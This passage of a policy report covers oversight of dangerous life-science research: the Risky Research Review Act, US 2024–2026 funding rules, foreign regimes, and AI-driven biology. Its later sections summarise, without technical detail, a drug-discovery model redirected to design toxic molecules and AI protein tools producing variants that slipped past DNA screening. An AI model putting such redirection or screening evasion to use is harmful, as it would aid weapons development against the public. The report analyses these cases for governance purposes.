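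In March 2025 Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) in the U.S. Congress. The bill would establish the Life Sciences Research Security Board as an independent federal agency, and no agency could fund high-risk life-science research without the Board's approval. In *Dr. Rand Paul’s Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved* (2025), Paul's office called the Board the first independent oversight body for such work.

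The President would appoint nine US citizens, after considering names suggested by the leaders of two congressional committees. One would be the executive director, a distinguished life scientist whom the Senate would have to confirm. The others would be five life scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert, all from outside the government. No more than four members could be current or former staff or subcontractors of the defence, homeland security and energy departments, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, or NIH's infectious disease institute. All members would get security clearances.

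Six of the nine would therefore be life scientists, and they could outvote the other members because the Board would decide by majority vote. The bill limits how much this favors researchers by treating participation in high-risk research as a potential conflict of interest, which could lead to a member's recusal or removal. Most of the scientists would probably come from other fields, and they would have access to secret evidence that journal reviewers never see. But they might still share biologists' general view of the value of research.

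Applicants would have to state under penalty of perjury whether their work was high-risk, and the funding agency would check the answer. The Board would then have 120 days to decide whether to approve the work. It would have to consider 11 factors, including whether safer methods could produce the same benefits, and could set minimum safety and security measures for work it approved. In an emergency, an agency could fund a project temporarily if the Board had not answered within 15 days. If ongoing work unexpectedly became high-risk, the researchers would have to pause it within 24 hours.

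One of the 11 factors is the "information risks" of the research, so the Board could refuse funding because a result would be dangerous to know. The bill does not explicitly let the Board restrict a finished paper. It also covers only federal funding, so the Board could not stop work paid for by a company, such as the horsepox virus work that Tonix funded. An applicant doing high-risk work would still have to disclose who funds all its active research.

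Koblentz, Gillum and Moritz (2024), in *A Risky Review of Research*, criticised a similar bill from the previous year. They accepted that it had improved, partly because its sponsors had added a biosafety expert and clearer definitions. But the Board could still choose to review any federally funded life-science project, not only dangerous ones. Federal agencies spent $42.5 billion on life-science research in 2020. The three feared that agencies would check every proposal excessively to avoid punishment, and that researchers would turn to private or foreign funders with weaker oversight.

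The 2025 bill keeps the features that drew these objections. Agencies would have to notify the Board of every life-science award they plan to make, but the Board could have at most 25 staff besides its members and a budget of $30 million a year, or about 0.07% of the 2020 spending. It could examine only a small share of these awards closely, which makes broad interference less likely but a backlog more likely.

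Koblentz and colleagues estimated that review could delay a project by up to 150 days, which is the Board's 120 days plus a 30-day notice period. But in the 2025 text, the 120 days start when the Board receives the notice, which the agency must send at least 30 days before the planned award. If everyone met the deadlines, a full review would delay the award by about three months, not five. This could still be a serious problem for a scientist whose staff depend on the grant.

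They also worried about political pressure. The Board would have to brief Congress every quarter, answer any member's request for information within 30 days and open its records to two committees. Evans and colleagues, who wanted a censor independent of elected politicians, would presumably dislike these duties too. But without them, the Board would answer to hardly anyone, and Congress is the main way for American voters to influence it.

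The American Society for Microbiology, which had written to the senators about the first version, was milder about the revision. Its *ASM Responds to Approval of Risky Research Review Act* (2024) described the revised bill's definitions as a step in the right direction. Supporters outside Congress mostly stress independence. In 2026 the Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* backed moving final approval from NIH to a commission "free of any government agency biases or private financial interests".

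A Senate committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 on 30 July 2025 (Herrin, 2025, *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*). According to the official record of the U.S. Congress, the bill reached the Senate's calendar that September, while the House version, H.R. 1864, was still in committee in January 2026. In August 2026 the tracking site Modern Action listed the Senate bill as still waiting for floor action. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Meanwhile, the executive branch has created its own review body, which only makes recommendations.

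### How the designs compare

| Design | Who reviews | Who appoints them | Do decisions bind? | Privately funded work? | Publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and Selgelid's independent authority | Scientists, security experts and ethicists | Not settled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maryland plan | Independent reviewers at local, national or international level | Varies by level | Yes | Yes | Mainly through review before the work starts |
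| German Ethics Council | National commission | To be settled by law | Researchers must consult it | Yes, if the law covers it | Mainly through rules on funding and conduct |
| German science academies | Committees of researchers, often with lawyers and ethicists | Research institutions | Mostly advice | Only if the institution takes part | Advice |
| Life Sciences Research Security Board | Six life scientists, two security experts and one biosafety expert | US President | Yes, on federal agencies | No | No, but it considers information risks |

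Of these designs, only Miller and Selgelid's authority could clearly stop a finished paper. The others mostly act earlier, when a refusal can still prevent the finding. Acting earlier avoids many of the legal problems of censorship, but nobody would have power over a surprising result from an approved or exempt project. Most of these reviews would not have covered the botulinum toxin, which doctors discovered in a patient.

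### How the public could take part

Asking the general public whether to publish a dangerous finding would reveal the finding. The Cambridge citizens' board of 1976 did not face this problem because it was judging a laboratory rather than a finding.

The public could help write the rules before a case arises. People can discuss whether to publish ways of defeating a vaccine without knowing of any, how large a benefit must be to justify a given risk, and whether a treatment should be available first. Specialists would then apply the rules in private. The democratic argument of Eyal and colleagues also supports this approach in practice. But rules cannot settle disputes about facts, such as the NSABB's disagreement over how dangerous Fouchier's virus was.

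An open invitation to comment is not enough to involve the public. OSTP's consultation on its draft policy for universities drew responses mostly from research institutions and scientists. The Senate bill does not even require the Board to seek public comment on its procedures, an omission that Koblentz and colleagues criticized. A majority of the Board could also add new kinds of research to the definition of high-risk work.

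Alternatively, lay members could see the secret material under a duty of confidentiality. American courts already let jurors without security clearances see classified evidence in some criminal trials. Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but the Senate bill would already let up to 34 members and staff, plus some people in Congress, see sensitive proposals. Two lay members would raise the 34 to 36, so it is hard to justify leaving them out on grounds of secrecy alone.

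In *Lawmakers Must Pass The Risky Research Review Act*, Nickels and Bhattacharya urged readers to tell their senators that "the people deserve a voice" in such experiments. The bill gives the public a voice only through the politicians they elect. None of the nine seats is for a lay member, and people in other countries, who might also catch an escaped or copied virus, could not serve.

A review body can also publish its reasons afterwards. The bill calls for an annual public report on the Board's decisions about high-risk research, with a classified annex for the sensitive parts. The report would name the institutions involved and include the views of any member who wanted to describe a problem. The public would learn much more than it did when HHS withheld the details of an unfunded proposal. But the drafting is flawed, because the first report is due 360 days after the Board sets up a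 panel of scientific advisers, and the bill provides only that the Board "may" set one up. Read literally, the bill would not require any report from a Board that didn't create the panel.

### What people say when asked

In 2020 Raina MacIntyre and colleagues published in *BMJ Open* an online survey of 552 adults, about half in Australia and half in the United States. They excluded people whose jobs might have biased them, such as medical researchers. At the start, 77% had not heard of dual-use research of concern, and 64% found it unacceptable or were unsure. After the survey gave them information about it, the share who saw a high risk of a laboratory accident rose from 29% to 42%, and the share who saw a high risk of bioterrorism from 34% to 44%. About two-thirds did not change their view of whether the research was acceptable.

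These results suggest that learning about the research does not automatically make people support it, though some scientists might hope it would. But the answers may depend heavily on what information the researchers chose to provide. Reading a short description is also very different from questioning witnesses for months, as the Cambridge board did.

In 2009 and 2010, British research funders held a longer discussion of synthetic biology, which includes building viruses from chemicals. About 160 members of the public attended a series of workshops around the country. Most gave the research conditional support, though they worried about misuse and about whether regulators could keep up. They wanted scientists to explain why they were doing the work, what they hoped to gain, what else it might do and how they knew they were right.

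A review body could put those questions to researchers without revealing dangerous details to the public. The dialogue is some evidence that laypeople can help set the rules. It is weaker evidence that they could judge a particular paper, since neither the workshops nor the survey asked anyone to do so. Researchers could test whether laypeople can do this by giving the mousepox or milk-supply paper to several lay and several expert panels, with the evidence available at the time, and comparing their decisions and reasons. Almost everything about these cases is already public, so the exercise would add little risk if the organisers left out the technical details.

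### Competence, delay and token members

A review body could ask its specialists to estimate the harms and benefits of publishing a finding, then let all its members, including laypeople, vote on whether the risk is acceptable. The usual objection to lay members is that they cannot understand the science. The earlier example of five voters showed that outsiders who understand it poorly can make a majority's decisions slightly worse, which is a good reason not to let laypeople estimate how easily someone could repeat an experiment. Their lack of scientific knowledge matters less when the question is how much risk strangers should bear for a possible vaccine, because virologists have no special expertise in that.

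Delay is a more practical problem. The Cambridge board took four months to consider one question, about as long as the Senate bill would allow for a whole review. But a standing panel would not have to learn the basics each time, and the bird flu papers were delayed for months even though no lay members were involved. During an outbreak even a few weeks might be too long, so a panel would need an emergency procedure.

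Lay members may also have little influence. NIH's guidelines have long required biosafety committees to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the local community. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, asked hundreds of these committees for their minutes and reported that many would not release them or seldom met. Even on a board that met regularly, a single lay member among nine would depend on the specialists for information and could easily lose every vote. Two or three lay members with their own scientific adviser and the right to publish a dissent would have a better chance of changing a decision, or at least of making their objections public.

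## 2020 to 2026: governments take over part of the decision

While Congress debated an independent board, two presidents changed the rules for federally funded research on their own authority. The White House issued a new policy in May 2024, ordered its replacement a year later, and in July 2026 banned federal money for the most dangerous experiments. Officials now make several judgements that scientists used to make, nearly all about whether an experiment takes place rather than whether anyone may publish the result.

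### Covid-19 and the politicians

The first known cases of Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, a Chinese city where scientists had altered bat coronaviruses, partly with American money. Those viruses were only distantly related to the one that caused the pandemic, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Some people think the pandemic began in a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to animals. This unresolved dispute affected policy.

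Before the Covid pandemic, the argument about risky experiments had mostly involved virologists, their academic critics and a few officials. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that it became more heated once politicians began asking where Covid had come from. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, a Senate bill of February 2025 would have cut off federal research grants to institutions that made certain viruses more infectious or harmful.

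In March 2026, NIH opened a series of public lectures with a talk arguing that Covid came from a Chinese laboratory. The Washington Examiner's *NIH hosts lecture making the case that COVID-19 came from a Chinese* (2026) reports that NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, told the audience that finding the pandemic's cause was essential to rebuilding trust in scientists.

The government published its funding ban on 28 July 2026. The next day Rand Paul, the senator behind the proposed security board, chaired a hearing at which Anthony Fauci testified. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Rand Paul*, Paul (2026) called the decision to fund research in Wuhan perhaps one of the worst in public health. He also raised Fouchier's ferret experiments, which were by then about 15 years old. Gounder, in *Fauci hearing fact-check*, found that the disputed definition of gain-of-function research had been rewritten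 six times in 13 years. A senator and a scientist could therefore agree about every experiment NIH had paid for and still disagree about whether any of them was gain-of-function research.

The origin dispute is about a possible accident. People who fear accidents want to stop the experiment, because the danger has existed for months by the time there is a paper. This probably helps explain why the new rules focus on funding and contain little about publication.

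### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

The May 2024 policy combined the separate rules for dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens that had developed since 2012. It put more studies under special review, though fewer than officials had proposed the year before. Zimmer and Mueller reported that attempts to recreate extinct pathogens would get the closest scrutiny, and that the policy also emphasised risks to animals and plants.

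Marc Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would not tell the public more about risky projects. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarised a commentary whose authors also expected concrete rules on whether and how such work could go ahead. The biosafety staff who discussed the policy that October were much less sure what it meant, perhaps because they would have had to apply it.

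On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that gave OSTP 120 days to replace the policy. The order also told agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while several other experts feared that its vague wording would cover useful, low-risk studies.

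NIH paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak. Some of the other projects studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly. NIH may have paused the tuberculosis projects because the government's definition includes making a microbe resistant to treatment, which researchers may do to understand how drugs fail.

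Supporters of tighter control were also unhappy, because OSTP missed its deadline. In September 2025, Britschgi (2025) reported in the libertarian magazine *Reason* that biosafety advocates feared the administration was retreating from its promise of meaningful restrictions. The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

### Who judges a project now

Earlier US rules relied heavily on lists of pathogens. The 2026 policy applies to any biological agent if the research could have serious consequences for society. This closes a gap in the 2012 list, which omitted SARS, MERS and horsepox. But it also requires judging each project's likely consequences, and the policy divides that work among the researcher, the institution, a federal review body and the funding agency.

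The researcher makes the first assessment, in a written statement that accompanies the grant application. It must take account of several kinds of risk, including "informational" ones. Engel-Glatter's interviews suggest that many scientists have never thought about misuse, so some honest assessments will be wrong. The policy requires yearly training to reduce these errors. An official at the institution must also certify each application, and the funding agency can flag a project that the researcher missed.

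If a project might become dangerous, the researcher and the institution's committee write a short comparison of its risks and benefits before applying for funding, and a full one if the agency is considering funding it. The committee has at least five life-science experts, none of whom has to be a security specialist. Members cannot have a conflict of interest, but they may be the researcher's colleagues, and they help write the plan they later supervise. Critics could therefore make much the same complaint of insularity about these committees as about those of 2014.

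The federal body is better equipped to judge misuse. Its members will be specialists in fields from clinical medicine and ethics to cybersecurity and law enforcement. Intelligence and defence agencies will be able to share information with it, which largely answers Selgelid's objection about secret evidence.

The body can add other fields to the list, but the policy restricts membership to "officials and subject matter experts", which seems to rule out laypeople. The US Government calls the body "public-facing" on its web page about the policy. The public will be able to see the members' names and read an annual report on their recommendations, but the body must leave sensitive security, commercial and personal information out of the report. HHS's earlier reviewers did not have to publish their names.

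After the body makes its recommendation, the agency decides. Bhattacharya wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funders could no longer mark their own homework, 虎嗅网 reports, but this is only partly true. NIH should find it harder to influence a single body serving every agency than its own reviewers. However, the agencies set up the body, the policy does not specify who appoints its members, and its recommendations are not binding. An agency that rejected the body's advice would still have to maintain that the project fell outside the ban. The White House also makes the final decision on how each agency carries out the policy.

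It is not entirely clear whether the body should weigh a project's benefits. It must make sure that the project does not meet the definition of dangerous research, which no benefit is supposed to justify. But according to a footnote to that definition, reviewers should weigh contributions to vaccines, treatments and similar products against the possible harm. A large enough benefit might therefore take an experiment out of the forbidden category, but the policy does not explain how large. For emergencies and urgent security needs, the body must be able to finish its review within 30 days.

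### Penalties and audits

Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science money for up to five years. They can face the same penalties for failing to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result, and the policy does not limit these penalties to deliberate concealment. New grants and contracts will also make compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the US government, so a false statement could lead to a lawsuit as well as the loss of a grant.

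These penalties are much stronger than anything in the journal editors' agreement of 2003, but they may work better on honest researchers than on dishonest ones. A researcher who is unsure has good reason to declare the project and accept a delay, or to choose a safer subject. Someone willing to lie has to get past the institution and the agency, and then risks an audit. However, at least three-quarters of the "no" answers would go unaudited each year.

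NIH wants to change the rules on accidents too. Its draft biosafety policy of August 2026 would cover any laboratory research with biohazards at an institution that receives NIH money, even if someone else paid for the project. According to NIH's summary (2026), each institution would have to give a written assurance that it will comply, which NIH would approve for four years at a time. The institution would also have to post the current members of its biosafety committee on its website and report any incident, including possible exposures, in its two highest-security types of laboratory.

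Before writing the draft, NIH held six regional listening sessions and heard from members of the public as well as scientists. It took comments until 19 October. NIH also proposed a standard form for committee minutes. The Sunshine Project reported in 2004 that many committees would not release their minutes, and this might help with that problem. But the draft deals with laboratory safety and does not make these committees responsible for deciding what to publish.

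### What happens to the paper

The 2026 policy leaves the final decision about a paper with its authors and the journal. It suggests only that journals "should consider" a review procedure for potentially dangerous work. If a journal asks, the authors' cover letter must describe their precautions, the committee's review, and any conditions the grant placed on information.

Those conditions are the government's main influence over publication. The plan for a risky project may include limits on sharing information, and the policy's listed safeguards include telling a journal's publisher about the work before submitting the manuscript. Early notice gives an editor time to find a security specialist before the manuscript arrives. The editors of the bird flu papers had to find one after receiving the finished manuscripts. The 2012 policy already allowed such conditions, but the new policy adds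 the threat of a five-year funding ban for a researcher who ignores them.

An agency could in principle use these conditions to restrict a paper, but it would then face the same export-control problems that hindered restricted access in 2012. The US Government says it does not intend the policy to impede publishing. Under another provision, however, research institutions are to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security or the security of research. This provision appears in a passage about institutions' own oversight, so it probably refers to their records, but a cautious university lawyer could apply it to a manuscript.

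The definition of serious consequences now includes information hazards, so a reviewer can count the danger of knowing a result as a reason not to fund the experiment. The Senate's proposed board could do the same. The change in definition follows the advice of Esvelt and of Lewis and colleagues.

The policy gives much less guidance on unexpected results. A researcher who gets a dangerous one must stop and report it, but the policy does not specify what should happen to the result. The team could still write it up, and the agency would have to rely on the terms of the grant, persuasion or classification to limit publication.

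Had the ban been in place earlier, NIH could hardly have funded the two bird flu studies, so there would probably have been no papers to argue about, and health agencies would not have had the findings either. The ban would not have affected the horsepox paper or settled what to do with the botulinum sequence.

### Research outside the ban

The policy's largest gap is work at institutions that take no federal money. According to a footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require a new law. A working group of officials will look for ways to manage the privately funded research.

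A university with federal grants can also do forbidden work with private money without breaking the funding ban. It has to report such work only once a year, so a paper could be published before the report is due. The government may treat these reports as confidential business information, so the public might never learn of them. The policy does not restrict most purely computational research.

American rules apply to foreign research only when American money is involved. Agencies may not fund life-science research in countries on an official list of concern, and elsewhere they must check that safety and security standards match those of the United States. In a joint statement with the Department of Education, the Department of Health and Human Services encouraged other countries to end dangerous gain-of-function research too, but countries that disagree can still fund their own.

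### The objections and the officials' answers

Few critics defended the old system as it stood. Lipsitch had argued for tighter rules for more than a decade, but he told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could apply the new ones in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, was harsher and thought the government intended "to put a chill on" all kinds of infectious disease research. She also pointed out that researchers do experiments because they often cannot predict the results.

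The American Society for Microbiology supported strong oversight in principle, but ASM (2026) objected to the policy's broad definitions, high penalties and unclear line between dangerous research, which is banned, and potentially dangerous research, which an agency can fund after review. An experiment with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome counts as dangerous, and one that "could potentially" produce it counts as potentially dangerous, but the policy gives no figure or example to show where one category ends and the other begins. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps to prevent and treat disease.

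People who work in hospitals had similar worries. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection prevention consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members. The gap is fairly clear from the earlier disputes. University committees mostly knew about accidents rather than misuse, and HHS's reviewers saw only the proposals that a funder sent them. The policy does not specify who would choose the new committee's members.

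Officials replied mainly by describing their aims. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said in an HHS press release that the government was replacing weak oversight with "clear, enforceable safeguards". Bhattacharya added that the overwhelming majority of biomedical research brings enormous benefits and that the policy would protect innovation. In a separate statement, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he called the policy the first explicit federal prohibition on such research. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), he set out these principles in the *Wall Street Journal*: some research is too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedicine must watch for risks, and researchers, institutions and funders must answer for their judgements.

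These good intentions don't resolve the complaint about vagueness. A tuberculosis researcher still may not know whether a particular experiment is legal to fund, and the 40 paused projects suggest that officials have at times read the definition very broadly. The best argument for the government's approach is that a precise list always misses something. The policy also excludes outcomes that experts would consider possible but highly unlikely, which should protect some ordinary research if agencies apply the exclusion sensibly. Much depended on the guidance each agency was supposed to write.

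### The autumn deadlines

If the deadlines are counted from the date on the policy, the agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue their guidance, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to create their committees. Some accounts put the dates about a week later because the government did not publish the policy until 28 July. The policy is also inconsistent about the guidance deadline, which is 180 days in one passage and 120 in another.

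By 5 December 2026, the October and November deadlines had passed by either way of counting, except for the longer 180-day period. There was still no clear public sign that the review body had members or that NIH had issued its guidance. The agencies may have done some of this work without announcing it, but the policy requires the body to name its members, and institutions need to see the guidance to follow it.

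The delay keeps scientists' projects on hold longer, even those that reviewers might eventually approve. NIH told researchers in a notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that paused projects would stay paused until its own requirements were in place.

Universities also need the guidance to find out whether the rules apply to them. The CITI Program, which trains researchers and compliance staff, noticed that one part of the policy requires a committee only where research might become dangerous, while another requires one at every institution with federal life-science funding. Cobb (2026) took the broader reading in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, written for a federation of scientific societies. Under that reading, a small college that studies plant growth might have to find five suitable experts for a committee even if it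 has no research for them to review.

### Britain, Denmark and the WHO

Britain and Denmark rely more on laws that apply whoever pays for the research. In Britain, a laboratory needs consent from the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, before it starts the most hazardous kinds of work with genetically modified microbes. A 2001 anti-terrorism law requires laboratories to tell the government if they hold certain pathogens, and allows the police to inspect their security. These laws let British regulators regulate private companies directly. The main research funders also ask applicants to consider misuse, but researchers, funders and journals still largely decide whether a result is too dangerous to share.

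Denmark passed a biosecurity law in 2008 that requires a licence to hold or work with listed biological agents. A government body, the Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness, issues the licences and inspects the laboratories. Companies need a licence just as universities do, which addresses the main gap in the American policy. A licensing system based on a list can miss an unexpected result with an unlisted agent, as the mousepox paper showed. Licences mainly control materials and the people who use them, so they have less effect on a finding that has already left the laboratory.

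In September 2022 the World Health Organization published a framework for the responsible use of the life sciences, with principles and practical tools for governments, funders, institutions, publishers and scientists. The WHO cannot license or forbid anything, so countries can adopt as much of the framework as they like. Pannu, Palmer and colleagues (2022), in *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, saw it as a reminder that many countries still lacked awareness of the problem and any structure for dealing with it. They wanted governments to make their rules more similar.

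Four years later that had not happened. In *Beyond Fauci*, Patnaik (2026) described oversight as "overwhelmingly national and fragmented" when introducing an analysis by Nishant Sirohi. In November 2026 WHO's member states were negotiating a system for sharing pathogens and the benefits of studying them, a broader version of the bargain over flu samples that had complicated redaction in 2012. They had not yet decided how the system should deal with biosecurity.

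## 2022 to 2026: findings made by computer, AI companies and mirror life

A dangerous finding can now come from a computer instead of a laboratory. According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, computer models can increasingly predict which animals a virus can infect and what a mutation will do, which used to require animal experiments. The result may be a dataset, a trained model or a test score that shows what a model can do. A company can produce any of these without a grant and publish it on its own website without going through a journal.

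This removes most of the points at which somebody could stop a finding. Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, write that oversight used to rely on things institutions could see, such as a grant proposal, a laboratory protocol, a manuscript or an order for DNA. A model's dangerous ability may lie in its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and other groups may be using the model before any committee has looked at it. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the computational biologist Anthony Gitter said that many developers of these tools "don't care about publications and have completely sidestepped this entire process". The milk-supply model of 2005 was also computational, but its authors wanted to publish in *PNAS*, so officials had a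 chance to object.

The US Government's policy of July 2026 does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new forms of biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on an official list of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make what the computer designed. There is a reasonable case for this, since most biological software is harmless and a design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. But the same policy lists information hazards among the serious consequences of research, and a dangerous design that anyone can download is already an information hazard.

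### A drug model turned towards poisons

In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited a North Carolina company called Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to give a conference talk on how people might misuse AI for drug discovery. The company's scientists had never thought about it. To prepare, they used a model meant for finding medicines to design toxic compounds instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons and new compounds predicted to be even more toxic.

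These were chemicals, not germs, but the question of what to publish was the same. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by Sean Ekins, who runs the company, describes how the team answered it. Ekins and his three co-authors left some details out of the paper. Spiez reviewed and approved the paper before they submitted it, although one of the four authors worked there. The journal's reviewers could see the withheld details, and they and the editor then cut more. After five months, the journal accidentally released the paper before telling the authors.

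The journal was more cautious than the authors or the government laboratory, which was unusual because journals had rarely asked for cuts on security grounds. The cuts reduced the danger from the data but left the idea in print, and the paper attracted worldwide press coverage, a phone call from the FBI and interest from the White House. Ekins later asked whether the work should have been done at all.

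*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, points out that nobody made or tested the molecules, so the study showed how easily someone could redirect such a model, not how toxic the products were. Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already had enough of them. That is a fair point about states, which can use existing weapons, but it is less reassuring about new compounds that are not on any inspector's list.

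*Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* reports that speakers at these conferences often feel encouraged to consider how their own work could be misused, which is what the Fink committee had hoped education would achieve. But in this case, the invitation also prompted the team to produce the hazard it then had to manage.

### The gaps in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order often check whether requested sequences resemble known dangerous ones. In late 2023 scientists at Microsoft began to study whether AI tools for designing proteins could defeat these checks. In computer tests, the tools produced altered versions of dangerous proteins that the screening software missed.

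Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), by its chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, explains that the team copied a practice from computer security, where people who find a flaw keep it secret until there is a fix. For ten months they worked in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to improve the software. They published in *Science* in October 2025, after the fixes were in wide use. The NSABB had included this kind of delay, with a clear end, in its list of options, but few authors had tried it.

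Before publishing, the team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity bodies and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company that took part, told the National Academies workshop that reviewers' opinions tended to follow their tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers could have an outsized influence, because authors would keep removing information until everyone was satisfied. The disagreement was also hard to settle with evidence, since testing whether the redesigned proteins worked as weapons would have meant making them.

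The team gave the sensitive data and software it had removed to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation. Researchers who want access must give their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides on each request. The material is divided into several tiers by hazard, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. The scheme also has rules for releasing material once the risk falls, and for passing it to another organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently.

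*Science* accepted this arrangement, and Microsoft believes it was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access. Officials had only weeks to build a similar system for the bird flu papers in 2012, and they failed. Microsoft had about two years, willing authors and money. It also did not need a government agency to withhold anything, so it mattered less that the law offered no option between publication and classification.

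IBBIS, which controls access to the data, is not completely independent of the study's authors. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS among the contributors to the study, along with employees of several companies that make or screen DNA. This probably matters less when deciding who may read the data than when deciding what to withhold, and people who helped find the flaw should be good at spotting suspicious requests. But a competitor or critic whose request was refused might reasonably want someone else to review the decision. Microsoft's account also doesn't mention consulting any laypeople. If the committee regularly published how many requests it grants and refuses, outsiders could better judge whether the scheme allows proper checking of the results.

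Such schemes are expensive for anyone without a rich sponsor. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes an unnamed small international organisation with very similar data. The organisation expected that its staff would need time to check each applicant, and that it might also have to pay lawyers to write agreements and deal with export controls.

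### Viruses left out of genome models

Some developers have tried to make a model safer by leaving some data out of its training. A genome model learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, and can then predict the effects of mutations or write new sequences. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released Evo 2, a model trained on the DNA of more than 100,000 species. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025) explains that its scientists excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data. They released the model's weights, code and training data.

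Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford and a co-author of the work, helped the team with responsible development, as did members of her laboratory. The announcement does not mention anyone outside the project with the power to stop the release.

The omission left Evo 2 poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026). But some of the same researchers later trained the released model further on such viruses and recovered part of the missing ability. The developer can't prevent this extra training once the weights are public. Leaving data out therefore delays others, as cutting the methods from a paper does, and the length of the delay depends on how easily they can get the data.

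EvolutionaryScale, which makes protein models, consulted more widely about its model ESM3. It tested the model itself, then asked outside experts whether the model made harm more likely and whether the benefits of release outweighed the risks. It left millions of viral sequences out of the openly released version. Nick Sofroniew of the company told the National Academies workshop that leaving them out made the model less useful to people who study viruses or develop vaccines.

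Sofroniew's experts agreed fairly easily, unlike the reviewers of the screening study. He thought this might be because his company had told them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks rather than hypothetical ones. That instruction keeps a discussion manageable but excludes much of what worries security specialists, who have to consider what a model might contribute to in a few years. The company also had considerable influence over the answer because it chose both the reviewers and the question.

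Another team made the opposite choice. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model that was trained on viruses and that its own developers judged to be low-risk, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. They may well be right, since the model's design also limits what it can do. But there is no common standard for how many such viruses are too many. The unilateralist's curse also applies to models as well as papers, because excluding data achieves little if another developer releases an equally capable model trained on it.

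Researchers can already turn predictions into living things. In August 2026 The New York Times (2026) reported on viruses designed by AI. Oliver Crook, a chemist at Oxford, expected that some might become useful in medicine. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins worried that people might ask such a model for a more dangerous version of influenza. Both men co-wrote the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues, so they are not on opposite sides of the dispute.

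### What AI companies tell the public

Companies that make general-purpose AI models test whether the models could help somebody develop a biological weapon. They usually report some of the results in a system card, a document published alongside a new model. Publishing the full test can be hazardous, because good questions and answers reveal the difficult steps and how to get past them. Even publishing a score could create an attention hazard, because an attacker could use it to choose which model to try. But if a company publishes no scores, the public has to take its word that the model is safe.

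AI models' test scores matter to the older argument about tacit knowledge. In October 2026 BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people to work on such risks, published an overview called *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026). It cites a report by the testing group SecureBio on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra as evidence that AI models outperform experts on tests of solving laboratory problems. If a model can tell a beginner why an experiment failed, a published method becomes more useful to that beginner, and removing it from a paper may protect the public more than it did in 2012. Laboratory work is still harder than a written test, because poor technique or faulty equipment can ruin an experiment even when the person understands the method.

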